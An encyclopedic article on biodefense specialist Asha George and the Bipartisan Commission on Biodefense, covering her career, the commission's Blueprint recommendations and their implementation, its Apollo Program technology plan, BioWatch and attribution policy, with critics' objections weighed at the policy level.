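# Asha George on Biodefense Policy and AI-Enabled Biological Threats

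## Asha George's career and how the commission works

Asha M. George is an American specialist in public health security who led the staff of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense from 2014 until at least September 2026. The commission is a privately funded group of former senior US officials. It studies how well the country can defend itself against biological threats and advises Congress and the White House on what to change. Biodefense means preventing, detecting, responding to and recovering from biological harm to a nation, whether from an attack, an accident or nature.

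Her views carry weight in Washington because of her experience and the people she represents. Before she took the job, she had worked on biological threats for the state laboratories, for foundations and contractors, and on the staff of the House of Representatives. She testified before congressional committees six times between 2019 and 2025. She also speaks for people whom members of Congress know personally, including a former Senate majority leader and a former chair of the House committee that handles much of the country's health legislation.

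### Career

George trained for the Army and for public health at the same time. According to the CV she gave the House in September 2025, she joined the officer cadets at Johns Hopkins University in 1984, finished the Army's parachute school in 1986 and earned a degree in natural sciences in 1987. For her master's degree at the University of North Carolina, she studied parasitology and laboratory practice and wrote her final paper on the Army's role in public health research and infectious disease control.

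George then served four years on active duty as a military intelligence officer. In 1990, before her battalion left for Saudi Arabia, she obtained security clearances for 700 soldiers in three weeks. During Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign that drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, she led a platoon that provided secure communications for the general commanding the XVIII Airborne Corps. She also served as an expert on the vaccines that troops needed for combat. She left the Army as a captain in 1992. In 1997, she earned a doctorate in public health from the University of Hawaii, with a dissertation on how American aid organizations prepare for danger abroad.

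George began working on bioterrorism before the anthrax letters of 2001 made it a national concern. From 1999 she ran emergency preparedness at the Association of Public Health Laboratories, where she coordinated the technical side of the Laboratory Response Network, a tiered national system of laboratories that test for biological agents. She then made grants at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, for work against biological weapons, and directed research for government contractors.

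From 2007 to 2011, during the 110th and 111th Congresses, George worked for the House Committee on Homeland Security, first as senior staff on a subcommittee for emerging threats and then as staff director of the intelligence subcommittee. She was the main author of a bipartisan bill on weapons of mass destruction, the WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2010. Writing it may have been her most useful experience for her next job, because the commission has no legal power and needs someone who knows how to turn a recommendation into bill text.

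According to her CV, she has led the commission's staff since 2014, though she also held contractor posts until 2016. While leading the staff, she also advised on biodefense in the Biden-Harris transition team for the Department of Homeland Security, according to her National Academies biography. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced in *Welcoming new board members* (2019) that she had joined its Science and Security Board, which sets the Doomsday Clock, in October 2019.

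Since 2024 she has also sat on the National Academies' Committee on Planetary Protection. The committee monitors guidelines meant to keep Earth's organisms off other worlds and to protect Earth's biosphere from anything that missions bring back. George calls this field astrobiodefense. She described it as "neither hypothetical nor fictional" in a statement quoted in *Bulletin board member appointed to National Academies of Sciences committee* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

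### Her present post

It is unclear whether George still runs the commission's staff. When the commission moved to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in September 2025, it announced that she would stay on as director (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025). Its May 2026 report on toxins, *Promote the Antidote* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026), lists her as director, as does a September 10, 2026 podcast entry on *Robert Bradley*, the Atlantic Council's profile page for one of her colleagues.

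Some ten weeks later, on November 23, Al Mauroni, who writes a newsletter on weapons of mass destruction, called her the "former executive director" in *The Continued Death of Bioexpertise* (Mauroni, 2026). He evidently means that she has left, not just that her title changed from executive director to director with the move, because he also mentions her "former connections with think tanks" and gives the Bulletin board as her current position. A departure in the autumn of 2026 therefore seems likely, but the evidence is one critic's passing remark, and no known announcement from the commission or the Atlantic Council confirms it.

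### Members, money and legal standing

The commission began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Its founding co-chairs were Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, and Joe Lieberman, a former senator from Connecticut. Lieberman served for nearly ten years, until his death in March 2024, as Ridge wrote in a tribute on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Our Team* page. Donna Shalala now shares the chair with Ridge. The toxins report of May 2026 lists ten commissioners:

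| Commissioner | Former office |
|---|---|
| Tom Ridge (co-chair) | Republican governor of Pennsylvania; Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Donna Shalala (co-chair) | Secretary of Health and Human Services; Democratic representative from Florida |
| Tom Daschle | Democratic majority leader of the Senate |
| Fred Upton | Republican representative from Michigan; chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
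| Anna Eshoo | Democratic representative from California |
| Jim Greenwood | Republican representative from Pennsylvania |
| Susan Brooks | Republican representative from Indiana |
| Kenneth Wainstein | Homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush |
| Margaret Hamburg | Commissioner of Food and Drugs under President Obama |
| Raj Panjabi | White House biodefense official under President Biden |

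Panjabi became the newest commissioner in February 2026 (Atlantic Council, 2026). He had been one of the commission's ex officio members, a second group that advises the commissioners.

Despite its name, the commission has no legal standing. Unlike the 9/11 Commission, it was not set up by Congress, and nobody has to testify before it, hand it documents or answer its reports. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with a long interest in pandemics and the risks of AI, funds it along with other donors whom the 2025 announcement does not name. Private funding keeps the commission independent of the agencies it assesses, but also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much donors' interests shape its choice of subjects.

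When the commission joined the Atlantic Council in 2025, Shalala said that it wanted to "expand our efforts internationally". The Atlantic Council described the move as a way to extend the commission's work to other countries that face biological weapons, accidents and epidemics. The Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, which wanted to cover biodefense, houses the commission. The commission still addresses most of its recommendations to the US government.

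When George testifies, she speaks for the commission. For a House hearing in February 2023 on how to investigate the origins of pandemics, George (2023) submitted one of the commission's reports as her written statement. In print, her views are harder to distinguish from the commission's. Her CV lists fifteen commission reports among her own books, although they carry the commissioners' names and state positions that the commissioners share. Her interviews and signed articles are a better guide to what she thinks. The Bulletin's statements come from a board of which she is only one member.

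### From concern to policy

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense usually starts work on a subject with a public meeting. The meeting resembles a congressional hearing, with commissioners on a dais and expert witnesses, except that the witnesses attend by choice. The commission held four in Washington in 2014 and 2015, on awareness of the threat, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery. These meetings supplied the material for the first Blueprint, the commission's main set of recommendations.

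The choice of witnesses determines what the commissioners hear. The Atlantic Council's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2025) announced fourteen speakers for a July 2025 meeting on the new administration's reorganization of federal agencies. They included Pennsylvania's state veterinarian, the District of Columbia's emergency management director and the head of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder. One stated aim of the meeting was to understand the administration's priorities, but none of the announced speakers was a serving official of the executive branch.

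The commissioners sometimes meet outside Washington. In April 2026 Upton brought them to the University of Michigan, where he had studied, and spent hours with research staff. Michigan's chief medical executive, Natasha Bagdasarian, told the meeting that tracking H5N1 bird flu can depend on voluntary data sharing, which financial disincentives may slow, according to the Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026). A federal agency might well leave such a problem out of its own account of its surveillance program.

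The staff then do further research and draft the report. The staff is small, and the toxins report lists George and two associate directors. John O'Brien, one of the associate directors, runs the research. He trained in bioengineering and studied the biosecurity implications of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he joined, according to the Atlantic Council's *John T. O'Brien* profile. The other, Robert Bradley, handles government relations and used to work for the Senate's homeland security committee.

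A finished report consists of recommendations, which the staff break down into smaller action items to give officials something definite to do. The 2015 Blueprint had 33 recommendations and 87 action items; the 2024 version has 36 and 185. For example, the 2024 report recommends that Congress make the president's national security adviser the leader of national biodefense and create a deputy to handle the daily work, as Axios reported in *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024).

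After publishing a report, the commission spends a long time trying to persuade policymakers. George testifies when a committee invites her, and Bradley leads the outreach to federal officials and other policymakers. George also briefed congressional staff in sessions called "Biodefense 101" in 2019 and 2025. Congressional staff change jobs often, so new staff need to be taught the basics. The commission also drafts plans for hearings that committees could hold, which together cover all 36 recommendations of the 2024 Blueprint. For the general public, it has produced a graphic novel on germ warfare, made with the writer Max Brooks, and a podcast about diseases in film and television.

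Only the government can turn a recommendation into policy. A member of Congress may put it into a bill, or a committee may put it into report language, the written instructions to agencies that accompany a bill. The president can act through an executive order or a directive. In the acknowledgments of *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thanks the White House and Congress for using all four routes. The 2025 announcement lists specific results, including the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and parts of the 2025 AI Action Plan. This is the commission's own account, and a match between a recommendation and a later policy does not prove that one caused the other, since agencies and other outside groups often press for the same things.

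The early steps can go quickly. In February 2026 the commissioners spent nearly five hours on toxins, poisons that living things produce, such as ricin and botulinum. The Atlantic Council's *Pick your poison* recording covers how hard it is to detect a toxin attack and trace its source, and how exposed the food supply is. The report came out in May. A meeting on AI, the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026), took place on June 4, and a policy brief followed in July. Government action is much slower. In September 2026 the Atlantic Council was still urging the White House to put the national security adviser in charge of biodefense, more than two years after the 2024 Blueprint made the same request.

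### Four sources of biological threat

George and the commission work with four sources of biological danger, and the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) sets them out together:

- **State weapons programs.** The article names Russia and North Korea as countries with active offensive programs and warns that others may be developing weapons in secret.
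- **Terrorism and crime.** Terrorist groups may be seeking biological weapons. Smaller crimes, such as poisoning one person with ricin, need far less skill.
- **Accidents.** A laboratory or other facility can release a pathogen by mistake, whether or not its work is legitimate.
- **Natural disease.** Outbreaks that nobody caused can still grow large enough to threaten national security.

The case for treating attacks, accidents and natural outbreaks together is that they are hard to tell apart at first and require much the same response. A doctor who sees several patients with the same strange pneumonia usually cannot know whether the cause is a weapon, a laboratory leak or an animal virus. Investigators may need months to find out, and sometimes never do. Meanwhile, the patients need a diagnosis and treatment, and health officials need to know how far the disease has spread. The same laboratories,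 disease reporting and drug stockpiles serve in every case, so a country that built a separate system for each source would pay several times for much the same equipment. It would also have to guess, at the start of each emergency, which system to use.

Divided offices create a related problem. The Atlantic Council article argues that a separate White House office for pandemics had split pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefense. It supports the Trump administration's decision to move that work into the National Security Council but objects to the staff cuts that came with the change. At the Michigan meeting, Bagdasarian made a similar complaint, calling public health, animal health and national security "very siloed".

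The argument is weaker for prevention, where the four sources differ most. The threat of retaliation may deter a government from using a weapon, but it has no effect on a virus in a poultry barn. Laboratory accidents call for safety rules and inspections, and terrorism calls for intelligence and police work. Using security language also risks turning ordinary public health into a security matter, which is part of Mauroni's objection to how George argues. George nevertheless wants more effort to go into prevention. "We're not putting enough emphasis on getting ahead of these biological threats," she told Axios in 2024. Prevention on all four fronts involves the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the FBI, and the health and agriculture departments, and none of these can give orders to the others. The commission proposes putting a single White House official above them.

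## The National Blueprint for Biodefense and what became of it

The main complaint of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is that almost every part of the US government has a role in biodefense but nobody is in charge of it. Its 2024 Blueprint lists 15 Cabinet departments, 9 independent agencies and one independent institution, the Smithsonian, with biodefense duties. The list includes the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but also less obvious members such as the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Postal Service and NASA. In Congress, 32 committees oversee some part of the work.

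The first Trump administration tried to run biodefense from one department, and the result supports the commission's complaint. A 2018 presidential memorandum put the Secretary of HHS in charge of a steering committee to carry out the country's first National Biodefense Strategy. According to the commission's March 2021 progress report, *Biodefense in Crisis* (also the title of the 2025 meeting), the committee could not make other departments attend meetings or hand over information. Its first assessment of federal programs, due in June 2019, reached the national security adviser in December 2020, most of a year into the pandemic. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also reported in February 2020 that the arrangement lacked a central authority over policy and budgets, though weak authority may not explain the whole delay.

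In her *Statement for the Record* to a House oversight subcommittee in June 2019, George called it an "enormous challenge" for HHS to gather facts about other departments' programs and costs. Part of the hearing concerned drug-resistant microbes. George warned that someone with few resources could produce such resistance on purpose, and asked the members to imagine the 2001 anthrax letters with a strain that antibiotics could not treat. Hospitals limited resistant infections by sending patients home as soon as possible, but she argued that in a large outbreak those patients would have nowhere to go. She wanted the government to plan for attacks and pandemics of this kind, and one person at the White House to have the power to make every department take part.

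### Choosing a leader

In 2015 the commission wanted the Vice President to lead federal biodefense. Every administration has a Vice President, who has ready access to the president and enough rank to settle disputes between Cabinet secretaries. The Vice President would also have reviewed each agency's biodefense budget.

No president took up the idea. The Obama administration considered it but instead set up an office for global health security and biodefense within the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. The first Trump administration closed that office, and the Biden administration reopened it. In February 2020, Trump put Vice President Pence in charge of the response to COVID-19, though not of biodefense in general. According to the commission, presidents have long appointed someone during a crisis and lost interest afterwards.

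In 2021 the commission conceded that putting the Vice President in charge of biodefense "did not appeal" to either administration. As a compromise, it proposed a deputy national security adviser who would work only on biodefense, overseen by the Vice President. By 2024 it had dropped the Vice President's role but kept the deputy, and it asked Congress to write the national security adviser's leading role into law.

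This choice fits poorly with the commission's earlier arguments. In 2019 George told Congress that the national security adviser had limited power to direct the government on such a broad strategy. Two years later the commission added that the adviser had too many other duties to give biodefense steady attention. A full-time deputy would solve the second problem but might not solve the first, because an adviser's influence comes from the president, and a law can't make a president listen. The commission seems to have settled for an arrangement that presidents might accept.

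### One strategy and one budget

The commission also wanted a single strategy to replace the many directives, laws and plans that dealt with biological threats. Congress ordered one in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, and the White House issued it in September 2018. The accompanying plan set out goals but assigned them to no agency and set no deadlines. According to the commission, the government had still not put the strategy into effect when COVID-19 arrived. The Biden administration's 2022 version gave more detail on who should do what.

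The commission now wants a full review every four years and a separate strategy from each of the 25 bodies on its list. These strategies could easily have little effect unless someone at the White House compares them with what the agencies spend.

Private groups had estimated federal biodefense spending at about $6 billion a year, excluding classified programs. In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, to add up all biodefense spending every year. The first analysis, known as the budget crosscut, appeared in January 2023 and put fiscal year 2022 spending at about $12 billion across 16 departments and agencies. The commission called it a promising start but objected that the budget office had not matched the money to the tasks that the strategy gives each agency. The commission also wants the president to send Congress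 a single biodefense budget request each year, with a five-year spending plan.

### From 87 tasks to 185

The second Blueprint has only three more recommendations than the first, but more than twice as many action items. Part of the increase comes from the recommendation for an Apollo Program for Biodefense, the commission's technology plan, whose 15 action items each refer to another of the Blueprint's recommendations. Without those 15, the second Blueprint has 170 action items.

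Most of the rest comes from the pandemic and from the commission's reports since 2015. The new Blueprint covers the air inside buildings, outbreaks in schools, crop diseases, organisms from space and the risks of AI in biology. It also repeats many old requests that nobody had met, including a formal system for attribution, which would establish where an outbreak came from and who, if anyone, caused it. Others are a senior intelligence official for biological threats and a bank of antigens, the substances in vaccines that train the immune system. The new list leaves out one idea from 2015, a coordinating council at the White House, but George said in May 2025 that the country could still use one.

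### The commission's own count

In 2015 the commission thought that the government could carry out its whole plan within five years. *Biodefense in Crisis* rates each of the 87 action items as things stood in January 2021:

| Rating | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 3 | Congress let the federal agency that funds new vaccines and drugs against biological threats award its own contracts again |
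| Partial action | 56 | The White House issued a national strategy, but without roles or deadlines |
| Inaction | 22 | The government had no formal system for using attribution findings in decisions |
| Crisis action | 6 | Vice President Pence took charge of the COVID-19 response |

Lieberman gave the same figures in a statement in the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *On Pandemic Anniversary, Commission Finds U.S. Remains at Catastrophic Biological Risk*. But the trade publication HSToday quoted him as saying that 54 items were partly addressed and 24 untouched, perhaps from an earlier draft. In both versions, the government had finished three items, or less than 4 percent.

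These ratings are the commission's judgments, and some are debatable. Its rating key explains what crisis action is but sets no threshold for partial action. The commission found no sign that anyone had included the Federal Emergency Management Agency in planning how to clean up after a biological attack, yet it recorded partial action. It recorded inaction on medicine kits for emergency workers and their families, although the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had studied the idea and turned it down, partly because it worried about antibiotic resistance and about children and pets getting into the kits.

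Even a completed item may not stay completed. One of the three was money for the National Animal Health Laboratory Network, which tests livestock for disease. Congress had raised the network's funding limit to $30 million a year, which permits the spending but does not provide the money. *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a September 2025 hearing, includes George's statement that annual budgets had long underfunded the network. At the same hearing, Representative Timothy Kennedy said that the Department of Agriculture had just paused two funding agreements with the network's laboratory at Cornell University.

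The six crisis actions were all responses to COVID-19. They included Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the vaccines, and a surge of congressional hearings. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warned that such measures might lapse once the pandemic lost its political urgency. To keep up the pressure, it opened a public tracker of its recommendations in April 2021, which it announced in *New Interactive Tracker to Provide Real-Time Updates on Federal Biodefense Actions* (2021).

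In 2024 the commission wrote that COVID-19 would not have taken "such a deadly toll" had the government promptly followed the first Blueprint. Nobody can test this claim. Better-prepared hospitals and earlier work on coronavirus vaccines would probably have saved lives, but many of the Blueprint's 87 items concern planning and authority, and their effect on deaths is very hard to estimate. In 2021 the commission had been more careful about the national strategy, writing that nobody would ever know what full implementation might have changed.

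### Checking the claims of credit

George has credited the commission with several later policies, and these claims can be partly checked against the dates and texts. The strongest is probably the budget crosscut, a rather technical analysis that the commission requested in 2015. The commission returned to budget reform in a 2018 report, and Congress requested the crosscut from 2019 and then made it a permanent duty. The match is also close in agriculture, where a 2017 commission report proposed an animal disease preparedness program and an animal vaccine bank, and the 2018 farm bill created both. The National Biodefense Strategy also followed the commission's call for one, although many people might have made such a general recommendation.

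George's claim about the Pentagon is weaker. She told the House in September 2025 that two provisions of the latest defense authorization act came from the 2024 Blueprint. The first requires the Department of Defense to review its readiness for biological threats in 2026 and 2029. The department had already completed such a review in 2023, before the Blueprint appeared, and the commission had asked for one every four years, not every three. The second provision raised the standing of the assistant secretary who handles nuclear, chemical and biological defense. The commission had wanted a new under secretary, a higher rank, overseeing three assistant secretaries. Congress moved in the commission's direction both times but did not simply adopt its text.

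### Food and farming

At the September 2025 hearing on attacks on agriculture, George used the budget crosscut to show how little biodefense money goes to agriculture. In fiscal year 2022 the Department of Agriculture spent $700 million on biodefense, while HHS spent $8.4 billion, 12 times as much. In fiscal year 2025 the National Veterinary Stockpile, which holds supplies and vaccines for animals, received $6.5 million. The Strategic National Stockpile, which serves people, received $980 million, about 150 times as much.

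The ratio does not measure how much the veterinary stockpile needs, and a country will reasonably spend more on protecting people than cattle. The Department of Agriculture can also borrow from a federal farm fund in an emergency, and a 2025 law directed another $233 million from that fund to animal health programs through 2030. George's case rests more on the possible losses. She cited estimates that African swine fever, a viral disease that kills pigs, could cost the American pork industry $15 billion in its first two years in the country and as much as $50 billion over the long run.

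She also told the House Committee on Homeland Security that terrorists might attack crops for the emotional effect. If wheat blast, a fungal disease, destroyed the harvest, people could in theory eat corn instead, but they would find no bread or flour in the shops. State and local officials would have to handle the first days of such an attack, and George said they needed time and money before they could take on more responsibility.

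### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

By May 2025, George was worried that the government was losing abilities it already had. In *The State of U.S. Biodefense*, an address to the commissioners that month, George (2025) described federal biodefense as "in chaos" after the new administration's cuts. She said that the country's grasp of biological intelligence was weak and its ability to trace an attack was compromised. She did not object to every cut, and reminded the commissioners that they had proposed closing failed programs such as BioWatch, a network of air sensors in cities. But she argued that closing a program does not remove the need for it, and that federal savings may only shift costs to the states or the armed forces.

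The address contains almost no figures for the cuts and few details about which programs had lost what. George acknowledged this, explaining that the facts were changing every day. The address is therefore better evidence of alarm among people who work in biodefense than of how much the country had lost.

Later evidence about the White House was clearer. In a September 2026 article, the Atlantic Council wrote that as many as thirty White House staff had worked on biological security by the end of the Biden administration. Citing *The Washington Post*, it added that after the cuts, at times no official worked exclusively on biosecurity. The Council was calmer than George had been in her address and warned against treating every reorganization as a loss of preparedness. It called for more staff, an updated national strategy, a stronger FBI capacity to investigate biological incidents, and a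 new version of the Pentagon's 2023 review. This last request suggests that the review required by law in 2026 had not yet appeared.

The article supports moving pandemic work into the National Security Council, whereas the 2024 Blueprint would have given the separate pandemic office more duties.

George's most disputed statements come from a video by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Mauroni quoted at length in November 2026. Asked how prepared the country would be for another pandemic like COVID-19, she answered, "We wouldn't be tracking it." She said Americans would not know what was happening until the disease arrived. Mauroni accepts that HHS has cut programs that help the states, but he does not see how this would prevent the country from detecting a pandemic. State health departments still employ epidemiologists, who would notice a new disease that was making many people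 ill.

George's May 2025 address partly answers this. She said the country was "increasingly reverting" to what she called a human sentinel surveillance system, in which officials learn of a disease only when people fall sick. Both she and Mauroni can be right, because she is talking about warning before an outbreak reaches the country, while he is talking about what doctors would see afterwards. Still, her wording in the video is hard to defend, because having less warning is not the same as having none.

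Mauroni also accuses George of stretching public health into a national security issue. In the video, she said that falling vaccination would weaken the population until a stronger nation could "push us around and take over". He mocks this as an invasion fantasy and says that he supports vaccines but would never defend them that way.

George made a narrower version of the argument in her address. She told the commissioners that theirs was not a public health commission and did not usually discuss diseases of purely public health concern. She raised measles and tuberculosis because, she argued, a sicker population is easier to attack, even with a fairly mild disease. She said some military doctrines aim at exactly this, but did not name one. Her argument is plausible for diseases that vaccines prevent and for hospitals that are already full when an attack comes. It does not support the claim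 about foreign conquest, so Mauroni's criticism on that point stands.

### Pandemics and weapons

Junaid Nabi, a physician who writes on health and security, objects to the idea that one system can deal with every kind of biological threat. His *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026) criticizes the 2022 federal strategy and does not mention George or the commission, but the commission's plan rests on the same idea. Nabi accepts that a shared system made sense while natural and weaponized germs had similar biological limits. He argues that AI now lets an attacker design a germ to evade defenses the government built for natural disease.

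Nabi gives three examples. First, the CDC looks for new variants of known germs in patient samples and could miss an artificial one that resembles nothing in nature. Catching it early would require monitoring DNA orders and laboratory equipment purchases. Second, officials stockpile drugs on the assumption that nobody has engineered a germ to resist them. Third, a government has to identify an attacker before it can punish or deter them, a problem that natural pandemics don't pose. Nabi believes that pandemic spending crowds out work on all three problems. He puts that spending at about $20 billion in fiscal year 2024, well above the $12 billion that the budget office counted for all of biodefense two years earlier. The two figures cover different years and probably different programs, which supports the commission's case for a common budget.

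The commission had already asked for much of what Nabi wants. It called for an attribution system in 2015 and rated the government's response as inaction in 2021. George told Congress again in her *Statement for the Record* (2023) that the country had no plan for attribution. The 2024 Blueprint also includes checks on DNA orders and an assessment of the risks at the intersection of AI and biology. Both Nabi and the commission complain that no single body brings the separate missions together. A White House leader could in principle run shared hospitals and laboratories alongside separate programs against deliberate attack.

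Nabi's point about priorities is harder to answer. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense admits that the government cannot do everything in the Blueprint at once, and in its summary it emphasizes six subjects: White House leadership, the national strategy, indoor air, funding for vaccines and drugs, the protection of critical infrastructure, and a replacement for BioWatch. Attribution, DNA orders and AI are not among them. An official with money for only a few of the 185 items could follow the commission's emphasis and still leave most of the gaps that worry him.

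## The Apollo Program: technology to detect, trace and stop outbreaks

In January 2021, when COVID-19 had killed more than 400,000 Americans, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense proposed a federal technology program to end pandemics by 2030. *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021) put the cost at about $10 billion a year. The commissioners accepted that outbreaks may be inevitable, but argued that a country with the right tools could keep an outbreak from becoming a pandemic.

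One official on the National Security Council staff would run the program full time. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would help choose and develop the technologies. Congress would fund the program for several years at a time, because vaccines and detectors take years to develop and steady funding attracts private investors.

### The Moon program as a model

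The commission named its plan after the Moon program because that program met a hard deadline with a large, coordinated effort. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, and American astronauts landed with 161 days of the decade left. The commissioners argued that ending pandemics is the easier task, because nobody in 1961 knew how to land on the Moon, whereas scientists already have what they need to stop pandemics. George and one of the co-chairs wrote in *The Case for a Pandemic Moonshot*, published in The New Atlantis, that the pandemic had created momentum for technologies the country had lacked the will to pursue.

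The comparison to Apollo makes the plan look easier than it is. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense admits in the report's appendix that some of the technologies exist "only as promising demonstrations or prototypes." Unlike a Moon landing, a defense against pandemics also has to keep working for decades against germs that evolve and attackers who adapt.

*The Athena Agenda* (2022), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's follow-up report, lists the costs of earlier national projects. The Moon program cost about $280 billion in today's money, nearly three times the $100 billion that the commission wants over ten years. The smallpox eradication campaign, probably the closest precedent in public health, cost only about $1.15 billion, but it targeted a single virus, for which a vaccine already existed.

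More than 125 experts contributed to the 2021 report, many through interviews and four online roundtables. The staff used no quantitative methods, and the report does not divide the $10 billion among the technologies, so the figure indicates the scale of the commission's ambition and is not a detailed budget.

### Fifteen priorities

The commission's fifteen technology priorities fall into five groups according to what they do:

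| Task | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Notice an outbreak | Widespread genetic sequencing; digital disease surveillance; a national public health data system; a national surveillance and forecasting center |
| Diagnose the sick | Noninvasive detection of infection; single tests for very many pathogens; rapid tests that people can use anywhere |
| Make and deliver vaccines and drugs | Vaccines for each family of viruses; drugs that work on many viruses; flexible manufacturing; needle-free delivery |
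| Block transmission | Better protective equipment; buildings that suppress pathogens; safer laboratories |
| Trace the source | Technologies to deter and prevent attacks |

### Following an unknown virus

Suppose a traveler brings an unknown respiratory virus into an American city, and one of the people she infects goes to the hospital. The doctor orders a standard panel for about 25 common respiratory pathogens, and every result is negative. The doctor may then treat the patient for pneumonia and look no further. The virus spreads until enough people are sick for someone to notice a pattern.

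Metagenomic sequencing might shorten this stage by weeks. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for. This would probably save more time than any other improvement in the chain, because tests and vaccines both depend on knowing the virus's genome. However, sequencing is still too expensive and complicated for routine use in most hospitals. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants cheap handheld sequencers that need few chemicals and little sample preparation. The United States also made poor use of the machines it had. In April 2022 the commission reported that the country was sequencing only 1 percent of its COVID-19 cases, while Britain was sequencing 9 percent.

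Software that scans medical bulletins and social media could give a warning before the traveler boards her plane. The company BlueDot noticed a cluster of cases in Wuhan on December 30, 2019, and alerted its customers nine days before the World Health Organization issued its public alert. The early warning did not stop the pandemic, which suggests that such software is of little use unless officials are ready to act on its warnings.

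Once scientists have the genome, developers can design a rapid test for homes, pharmacies and airports. The commission considers a test that takes more than three days "essentially useless" for controlling an outbreak, because tracing an infected person's contacts becomes harder each day. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some Americans waited weeks for laboratory results. Regulation is one obstacle, and the commission wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider how far a test would reduce transmission as well as how well it serves an individual patient.

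The commission wants at least one vaccine candidate for every virus family known to infect humans, tested in people at least as far as Phase 1, the first safety trials. The plan depends on the number of these families having leveled off at about 26, even as scientists keep discovering new viruses. If the traveler's virus belonged to one of these families, developers could adapt a vaccine design they had already tried.

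COVID-19 shows how much time a prototype vaccine might save. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health made their first batch of vaccine 25 days after China released the genome, but the United States still waited almost a year for usable vaccines. Most of that time went into testing and manufacturing. A prototype can shorten those steps but not remove them. Nobody can show that a vaccine protects people from a virus that has not yet appeared, so the large trials would still have to wait for the outbreak. The commission nevertheless wants the FDA to be able to authorize new vaccines within 100 days.

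Companies also have little financial reason to develop products for a disease that may never come. According to the commission, the industry dropped alisporivir, a drug that worked against dengue, hepatitis C and the first SARS virus, because it doubted the drug would be profitable. HHS set up centers to produce vaccines quickly in an emergency, but quality problems at one disrupted the supply of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. By the end of that year, only one center remained.

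Cleaner indoor air could slow the virus before a vaccine is available. Air filters and better-designed airflow start working before anyone knows an outbreak has begun, and they don't require people to change their behavior. But refitting buildings is expensive, there has been little research on what works best, and state and local governments write most building codes. Federal money may also favor medicine. Jacob Swett, whom the commission thanked for his leadership on the 2021 report, later raised this problem in *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, written with Patel. They argued that artificial constraints tie some of the government's biodefense resources mainly to pharmaceutical products.

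Investigators would meanwhile try to find out where the virus came from, which could help prevent a second release, though it would not slow the first outbreak. Machine learning programs can look for signs that someone has engineered a genome, and may help to identify the laboratory responsible. To train these programs, scientists would have to assemble large collections of natural and engineered DNA before an attack. The commission judged in 2021 that attribution, the work of tracing a pathogen to its source, had made only "small strides" since the anthrax letters of 2001.

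### BioWatch

The Department of Homeland Security already runs BioWatch, a system for detecting biological attacks, but it would miss the traveler's virus. The George W. Bush administration set up BioWatch in 2003. George (2022) told the Senate homeland security committee in *Addressing the Gaps in America's Biosecurity Preparedness* that the network takes air samples in outdoor public places in 35 metropolitan areas. Workers collect the samples by hand at least once every 24 hours, and public health laboratories test them for five biological agents.

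George told the senators that BioWatch's equipment performs badly and its results take too long. In her view, hospitals would be filling with patients before BioWatch confirmed an attack. Its designers also chose only a handful of agents that countries had already turned into weapons, so it was no help in tracking COVID-19. According to George, BioWatch had hardly changed in almost two decades and still cost $80 million a year.

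In 2018 the department began a program to replace it, Biodetection 21, which relied on an unproven algorithm to recognize unusual particles in the air faster. The new system would at first have worked only indoors, so the old outdoor samplers would have stayed. The department paused the program in October 2021 after recognizing the limits of this approach.

George asked for a replacement for BioWatch rather than an immediate shutdown, partly because she believed Congress would never end the program without a successor.

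It is less clear that a good replacement exists. The Homeland Security office in charge argued that the basic science for reliable detectors was missing. George disagreed, citing indoor detectors that the Department of Defense had already installed and measured, and NASA technology that engineers could adapt. Her statement includes no performance figures, and a detector that works inside a building may not work on a city street. She also said the national laboratories ought to be able to improve on equipment they had designed more than 18 years earlier, which is a reasonable hope but doesn't show that they can.

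The department's other main biosurveillance program, the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, lacks authority, a problem that better sensors would not fix. The center was supposed to combine health data from across the government and give early warning, but Congress never required other agencies to provide the data. George said that the center received little of it and relied on public sources for many of its products.

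### Tracing an outbreak to its source

A year later, George told a House subcommittee that the government was just as badly organized for attribution. In *Challenges and Opportunities to Investigating the Origins of Pandemics*, George (2023) says that police, health officials, scientists and intelligence agencies would all take part in an investigation, but that they have different rules about sharing information and nobody is in charge of combining their findings for the president.

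A president might impose sanctions or go to war based on a judgment about where an outbreak came from. George noted that American strategy for deterring biological attacks includes a possible nuclear response. She asked Congress to require a working group of federal agencies to design a permanent system for making these judgments, with clear roles and a way to settle disagreements about the evidence.

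The government's forensic laboratory for biological attacks belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, but the FBI is its only user. George told the Senate in 2022 that this arrangement effectively adds Homeland Security money to the FBI's budget, which Congress does not allow. There had been some progress on intelligence by 2023, after Congress put one center's director in charge of biodefense within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

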